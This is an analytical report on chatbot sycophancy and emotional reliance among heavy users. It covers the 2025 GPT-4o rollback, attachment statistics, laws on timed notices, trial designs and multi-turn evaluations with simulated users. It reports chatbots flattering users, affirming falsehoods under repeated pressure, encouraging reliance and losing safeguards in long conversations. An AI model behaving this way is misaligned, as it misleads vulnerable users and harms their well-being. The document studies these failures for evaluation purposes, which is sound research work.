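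Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses and their usage patterns. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and put more weight on the positive results.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the A/B test results are good.

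OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with features that people tire of. But people can enjoy a chatbot while becoming lonelier, as in the large French trial.

The case is also not evidence that heavy use turned a benefit into a harm, because OpenAI published no results by amount of use and did not report measuring anyone's well-being. A direct test for sycophancy could have revealed the problem before release. A longer test with the same metrics was not the main thing missing, since the problem became obvious within three days.

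### What companies disclose about reliance

According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment before its joint research with MIT. At the time of the rollback, its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users and 0.03% of its messages showed signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people.

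We can't tell from the overall share of users who show signs of attachment whether attachment is concentrated among heavy users. Both columns of invented figures below describe a million users, of whom 5% are heavy users and 1,500 show signs of attachment, so the overall share is the same in both.

| | Number of users | Attached, if spread evenly | Attached, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50,000 | 75 (0.15%) | 1,000 (2%) |
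| Other users | 950,000 | 1,425 (0.15%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1,500 (0.15%) | 1,500 (0.15%) |

In the second case, one heavy user in 50 shows signs of attachment, so a company would have good reason to look first at what it offers heavy users. The overall share can also fall without anybody becoming less attached. If 500,000 new users join and none is attached, the share drops from 0.15% to 0.10%. This matters for a growing product. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* put weekly users at over 900 million in February 2026.

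The share of messages is just as hard to interpret. The following estimates assume that OpenAI counts a user as soon as one message shows signs of attachment. If these users send as many messages as everybody else, a fifth of their messages show such signs (0.03 / 0.15), which suggests that attachment is common throughout their conversations. If they send ten times as many, only one message in 50 does, which suggests that attachment appears occasionally in very heavy use.

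In a breakdown by use, people who send more messages have more chances of a false alarm. If software wrongly flags one message in 10,000, it will flag about 0.1% of people who send 10 messages a week and almost 10% of people who send 1,000. Comparing the share of messages flagged in each group, instead of the share of people, avoids this problem. The company should also separate voice from text. In an early analysis by Phang and colleagues, most of the emotional signs they looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text conversations.

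OpenAI also estimated that an update had led to about 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. That figure describes the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show whether users became less attached. To find out, OpenAI could compare attachment between randomly chosen users of the old and new versions, separately for light and heavy users.

In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI reports growth by age, geography and gender, which it inferred from users' names. Sorting users by how much they chat should be easier, because the logs record usage directly.

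### Time thresholds in law

New York, California and China require chatbots to show notices after a certain time. The interval is three hours in both New York (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) and California, under SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). China's rules on human-like AI services followed in July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

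| Place | In force since | Who gets the notice | When | What it must tell them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continuing use | They are not talking to a human |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Users the company knows to be minors | Every three hours of continuing use | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
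| China | 15 July 2026 | All users of services that offer continuing emotional interaction | Every two hours of continuous use | To watch how long they are spending |

The Chinese reminder applies to all users, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Users who show signs of dependence get an additional warning that they are talking to an AI. Latham & Watkins' summary instead ties the reminder itself to signs of dependence. Providers must also offer time limits in a special mode for minors, but the rules don't specify a number of minutes.

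None of the three texts cites evidence for its threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the California law, mentions that average Character.AI users spend around two hours a day on the platform, but that figure doesn't measure the effects of this use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) includes a letter in which a supporter of a later bill mentions the link between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness. But participants in that research chose how much to use ChatGPT, and the bill concerned sexual content rather than time spent with chatbots.

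The two- and three-hour thresholds for reminders are also far above the amount of use in most trials. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT voice trial averaged 28 minutes a day, less than a quarter of China's two-hour threshold. Participants in the relationship-seeking trial talked for 5 to 10 minutes per session. The Stanford experiment may have included people who chatted for hours, but it estimated the effect of stopping, not of crossing a threshold. So trials don't yet show whether a reminder after two or three hours comes too late, or whether people need one.

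These laws also count time in one stretch, which can differ greatly from a person's daily total.

| Pattern of use in a day | Total | Reminders after two hours (China) | Notices after three hours (New York, and minors in California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conversations of 40 minutes, hours apart | 200 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| One conversation of 150 minutes | 150 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| One conversation of 190 minutes | 190 minutes | 1 | 1 |

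The person with the highest daily total gets no timed notice. If the harm comes from losing time with other people, the daily total is probably the better trigger for a notice. None of the laws defines how long a pause must be to reset the timer.

China's rules are more likely than California's to produce useful data. Providers must assess the safety of a service at launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the assessment must cover how long people use it. California requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals and on how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't allow anything else in those reports, so they can't include a breakdown by amount of use.

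### Using a limit to gather evidence

OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, but it didn't report their effect in its October 2025 announcement. A company that introduces a reminder for everyone at once can compare use before and after, but it can't separate the reminder's effect from the effects of a new model, a school holiday or anything else that changed that month.

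Randomising the reminder solves this. The legal notices are minimum requirements, so a company can test earlier ones. It might randomly assign adults who chatted for more than an hour a day in the previous four weeks to get a reminder after 30 minutes, after 60 minutes or only when the law requires one. The wording is also worth testing, because telling people to take a break may work differently from telling them that the chatbot isn't human. The company could randomly give people one message, the other, both or neither, as far as the law allows.

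A reminder may change use too little to show whether long use is harmful. Suppose that cutting use by an hour a day would reduce heavy users' loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations, and that smaller cuts would have proportionally smaller effects.

| What the company randomises | Average cut in daily use | Fall in loneliness | Heavy users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 6 minutes | 0.02 | 39,250 |
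| Daily limit that is on by default but easy to switch off | 30 minutes | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Fixed daily cap | 60 minutes | 0.20 | 392 |

If a reminder trial with 2,000 people found no change in loneliness, that result would provide almost no evidence about the effects of long use. The trial could still show whether the reminder shortens use, which the company can measure precisely from its logs.

A default limit may be a good compromise. It changes use more than a reminder does, and people who want to keep talking can switch it off. The company has to compare everyone who got the default, including people who switched it off, with everyone who didn't get it. Like any encouragement design, this trial provides little evidence about how a limit would affect the people who switch it off.

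The company should also ask participants about their use of other chatbots, as in any trial of a cap. No limit should cut off a person in crisis, and some people may need a warning before a conversation ends.

A company that has already decided to introduce a limit can still test its effects by randomising when people get it. Half of its heavy users might get a default one-hour limit in January and the other half in April, and both halves would answer the same loneliness questionnaire at the end of March. The second half would serve as a control group for those three months. If the first half were lonelier, the company could change the limit before extending it to everybody else.

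## Evaluating models before release for effects that depend on use

Randomised limits and A/B tests produce evidence only once people are using a model. Before release, developers rely mainly on automated evaluations. In the most useful kind, one language model simulates a user, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model grades the replies.

A pre-release evaluation with simulated users can show how a chatbot's behaviour changes with the length of a conversation, the number of earlier sessions and its memory of them. It might show, for example, that the chatbot encourages a lonely user to phone a friend in 90% of replies early on, but in only 60% after a hundred messages. It can't show whether real people would phone their friends less as a result. A simulated user can fill in a loneliness questionnaire, but it has no social life for the chatbot to affect, so its answers only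 predict what a person might write.

A chatbot that behaves the same in the hundredth minute as in the first can still harm heavy users by taking up time they could have spent with other people. A good result in an automated evaluation is therefore some evidence that the chatbot's behavior doesn't get worse with use, but no evidence against this kind of harm.

### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

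OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published results for three of its 2025 models in a post on protecting users' well-being. The table shows how often the models responded appropriately in tests about suicide and self-harm.

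| Model | Single messages | Longer conversations | Real conversations, continued partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages, but differ by up to 30 points in longer conversations and up to 55 in continued conversations. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the drop from the first column to the others doesn't measure the effect of length alone. In the last column, each model took over a conversation that already contained another model's replies, so the score partly reflects how well it departs from the approach in those replies.

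OpenAI uses similar material. According to its system card for GPT-5.1 (the developer's report on the model's safety tests), its offline tests typically use very long conversations that contain bad replies from past models. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

Results for short and long conversations don't always change together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that these models gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about the same as Mythos 5 over several turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it).

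### A weaker model, or just more chances to fail

Few evaluations publish a full curve. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who insists on a false belief for up to 25 turns, responding each time to the chatbot's last reply. They used 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, and recorded when each chatbot asserted the falsehood itself. The third and fifth columns are calculated from their figures.

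| Turns | GPT-5.6 Terra: gave in so far | Gave in during the last five turns, of those still holding out | Gemini 3.1 Pro: gave in so far | Gave in during the last five turns, of those still holding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 45% | 27% | 93% | 86% |
| 15 | 53% | 15% | 96% | 3 of 7 |
| 20 | 58% | 11% | 97% | 1 of 4 |
| 25 | 65% | 17% | 97% | 0 of 3 |

The share of conversations in which the chatbot "gave in so far" can't fall, because each conversation ends when the chatbot gives in. It would rise even if the chatbot had the same small chance of giving in at every turn. GPT-5.6 Terra's results look much like that, but Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have become more likely to give in after the fifth turn. The first five turns contain only four challenges, but that difference is too small to explain a jump from 51% to 86%.

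The later figures are harder to interpret because the remaining questions are the ones on which a chatbot is least likely to give in. The later figures could therefore hide some weakening in GPT-5.6 Terra too. The cumulative figure is still relevant to heavy users, because a chatbot is more likely to confirm a falsehood to someone who argues for 25 turns than to someone who stops after five.

The chatbots could usually still recall the right answer when they gave in. In 76 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 92 failures on these questions, its written reasoning still contained the correct fact. The chatbot's position weakened after 44% of turns with emotional appeals, compared with 22% of turns with plain contradiction. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the chatbot was already wavering.

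Shorter conversations can show a similar pattern. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 everyday scenarios with five user messages each. In the 390 that tested for sycophancy, eight current models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the time, and 94% of the failures the grader cited came after the first reply. This is only modest evidence of drift, because four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would give 80%. The simulated users also followed plans in which pressure builds.

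In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded every turn rather than giving each conversation a single grade. They made 30 simulated users by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking closeness with the chatbot. Each user talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased over the turns, more steeply with users showing signs of mania or psychosis than with those who feared abandonment. It was generally low with users showing signs of obsessive-compulsive disorder, except when they sought closeness or permission for something risky, and an average over all 30 users would hide such exceptions.

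Conversations could end early once the chatbot had clearly failed, which removed some of the worst cases from the later turns, so the true rise may be steeper. But if the simulated users also made harder requests as they went on, some of the rise is due to the requests rather than the chatbot.

### A procedure that gives a curve

The longest of these three tests stops at 25 turns, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that their test doesn't cover relationships over many sessions. An evaluation aimed at heavy users would need longer conversations and a way to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the requests.

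| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Give each simulated user a set history | A job, two close friends, a recent breakup and 30 earlier sessions |
| Send the same test message at turns 1, 20 and 100, in separate copies of the conversation | "I might skip my friend's party and stay in to talk to you" |
| Repeat in sessions 1, 10 and 30, with memory on and off | The chatbot either can or can't see the earlier sessions |
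| Grade different behaviours separately | False agreement, encouraging reliance, setting boundaries, warmth |
| Report every point on the curve | Share of acceptable replies, number of conversations and confidence interval |

If a model's replies to the same message are worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, something earlier in the conversation must be the cause. Comparing runs with and without memory shows whether the change carries over between sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad replies from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 430 separate conversations at each turn tested.

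The histories can also change during the conversation. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients whose thoughts and emotions change during therapy sessions, and used them to test six AI agents on alcohol use disorder. This is more realistic than testing with a fixed personality, but the changes still come from a model of patients rather than real patients.

*INTIMA* (2025) offers usable definitions for boundary-setting. A reply reinforces companionship if, for example, it presents the chatbot as better than human company or tries to prolong the conversation. A reply maintains boundaries if the chatbot resists being treated as a person or encourages the user to seek support from other people.

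Grading these behaviours separately from warmth prevents the common mistake of rewarding sycophancy as if it were warmth. *CompanionBench* (2026) argues that a single empathy or warmth score does this. But optimising only against sycophancy can make replies less empathetic. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but replies that ignored or distorted what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of conversations in their empathy scenarios. A prompt written to balance the two reduced sycophancy failures to 24.9% and almost eliminated the replies that ignored or distorted what users had shared, though the researchers had tuned it to their own grading rules.

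The reason to report a curve is clearest with two invented models.

| Acceptable replies | Turn 1 | Turn 20 | Turn 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Model B | 99% | 97% | 86% | 94% |

The average score doesn't show that Model B behaves better with people who stop after 20 turns, while Model A behaves better with people who continue to 100.

### Checking the simulated users

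The score depends on the simulated user as well as the chatbot. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of SPINE's factual questions within five turns with fixed scripts, and on 50% with the adaptive user. Replacing the model that played the user with a weaker one cut the 25-turn figure from 92% to 75%. A developer therefore has to use the same simulated user when comparing two chatbots, and can't treat the score as the rate at which real users will meet the problem.

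The grading model also needs checking. Tang and colleagues had a person label 100 turns, and the model's labels matched the person's on 88% of them. Agreement may be harder to reach on emotional matters. In the October 2025 tests, OpenAI's automated grader rated 97% of GPT-5's replies on emotional reliance as compliant, up from 50% for the previous version. But when clinicians judged replies on mental health, reliance and suicide, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The 97% therefore measures compliance with OpenAI's written policy, which experts might disagree about.

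Developers should also test the product people will use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that chatbots behaved very differently when tested in the chat interface than when tested through the API, the connection that software uses to reach a model directly. It also found that conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour could differ greatly in how that behaviour changed from turn to turn.

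Researchers can check the simulation against real transcripts by comparing how long people's messages are, how often they disclose distress and how soon they give up arguing, separately for light and heavy users. They can also replay real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations from the previous model and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply. The requests are realistic, but every earlier reply comes from the old model, so this method can't show whether the new model would have led the conversation in a different direction over 100 turns.

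The strongest check of a simulation is whether it predicts what happens after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes a simulation that may have failed this check. OpenAI ran long conversations with deliberately difficult simulated users and measured the share of replies that complied with its policies.

| Topic | Previous default model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
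|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI identified only the fall for self-harm as statistically significant. It saw no increase in bad responses on any of the three topics in its online experiments and says it will investigate the difference.

The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones. But the online experiments could also have missed a real change, because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a test with a million messages would contain only about 500 such messages, and fewer from long conversations.

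The percentage of replies that fail also understates how likely a heavy user may be to encounter a failure. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20% chance of containing at least one failure on emotional reliance at the old rate (1 − 0.989²⁰) and a 55% chance at the new rate. Real failures probably cluster, which would lower both figures. OpenAI could settle the question by reporting the results by turn.

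Evaluation across separate conversations is newer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which typically no single message reveals the danger, and repeats them with a safeguard that summarizes warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI says its work on such summaries focuses on self-harm and harm to others. Growing reliance on a chatbot also develops over many conversations, so detecting it would be a natural next use for these summaries.

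### From a model's score to people's attachment

Kirk and colleagues provide the best available link between an automated score and an effect on people. Besides running the relationship-seeking trial, they collected one reply to each of 100 prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 graded each reply from 1 to 10 for how relationship-seeking it was. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

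They graded their steered Llama model in the same way, so they could place the other models on the scale of λ, the strength of the steering vector. The median 2025 model was at λ = 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39), or 0.27 in another version of the paper. In the human trial, attachment was highest at λ = 0.5. If that pattern holds for other models, making the median model slightly warmer would increase attachment, but making it much warmer would reduce it.

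In a separate test with a different grader, each unit of λ added 2.39 points to the score. The yearly trend is therefore worth roughly

0.95 / 2.39 = 0.40

units of λ. At that pace, the median model would pass λ = 0.5 in about seven months and reach 0.68 after a year. Nobody should treat this as a forecast, because developers can change course, but it shows that the peak is close to where models already are.

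The invented cubic curve from the discussion of the trial, 10λ − 4λ² − 8λ³, also peaks at λ = 0.5 and shows what this does to a simple warmth score.

| λ | Score compared with the median 2025 model | Attachment on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | +1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | +1.7 | −2.0 |

Two models that differ by a whole point in λ can produce the same attachment, while a model between them produces more than either. A benchmark that treats warmer models as always better or always worse would rank at least one of these models wrongly. A developer also could not reduce risk by raising λ past the peak in attachment, because sycophancy and the belief that AI is conscious both kept rising with λ.

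#### Where the link could break

The curve showing how people respond comes from one steered Llama model. Another model could get the same score by joking more and claiming fewer feelings, and people might respond to it differently. People rated the steered Llama's warmth, but only GPT-4.1 graded the other 100 models. The exact peak is also uncertain, and if attachment peaks at 0.3, the median model is already at the peak.

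The trial's participants were UK adults who had short weekday conversations. Teenagers, or people who talk for two hours a day, may become most attached at a different level of warmth. The scores also come from single replies. If a model grows warmer as a conversation goes on, a light user might get the equivalent of λ = 0.28 and a heavy user 0.5 or more. The two users would then differ in the warmth they receive as well as in how much they use the model, and a score from the first reply would apply only to the light user.

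Researchers could test the link directly by choosing four unsteered models whose scores correspond to λ = 0, 0.28, 0.5 and 0.8, randomly assigning people to use one for a month, and measuring attachment. If attachment peaks with the model at 0.5, the score predicts attachment for models other than Llama. Repeating the test with hour-long sessions would show whether it also does so under heavy use. Even a successful test would only justify predicting attachment, since relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on mental health in the original trial.

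### When to test on people before release

Developers can't run a long human trial of every model. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's June 2026 default model after six weeks, so a 12-week trial would have outlasted it. Developers can instead run human trials on features and traits, such as voice, memory or a range of warmth, and use automated evaluations to check whether each new model stays within the range tested in those trials.

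| Change | Minimum before a full release |
|---|---|
| An update whose curves match the previous model's at every length, with and without memory | Staged release with monitoring |
| More or less warmth, within a range already tested on similar users for similar lengths of time | Staged release, with attachment measured in heavy users |
| A feature likely to make people talk much longer, such as voice | Human trial that includes heavy users |
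| Warmth, memory or session length outside the tested range | Human trial |
| A companion for teenagers or people in distress | Human trial, starting with adults who are not in crisis |

In a staged release, the company gives the model to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This works when harm appears quickly, the company can see it, and withdrawing the model undoes it. A rise in rude replies meets all three conditions. But loneliness may take months to develop and doesn't show in the logs. People who have grown attached to a chatbot may also be distressed when the company withdraws it.

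A staged release is a human trial if the company chooses the first users at random and surveys them alongside a comparison group. It is still the wrong first step for a feature that could seriously harm heavy users, because those users never agreed to the risk. A trial with consent, regular check-ins and a rule for stopping early would expose fewer people and could recruit the heavy users whom a small random release would mostly miss.
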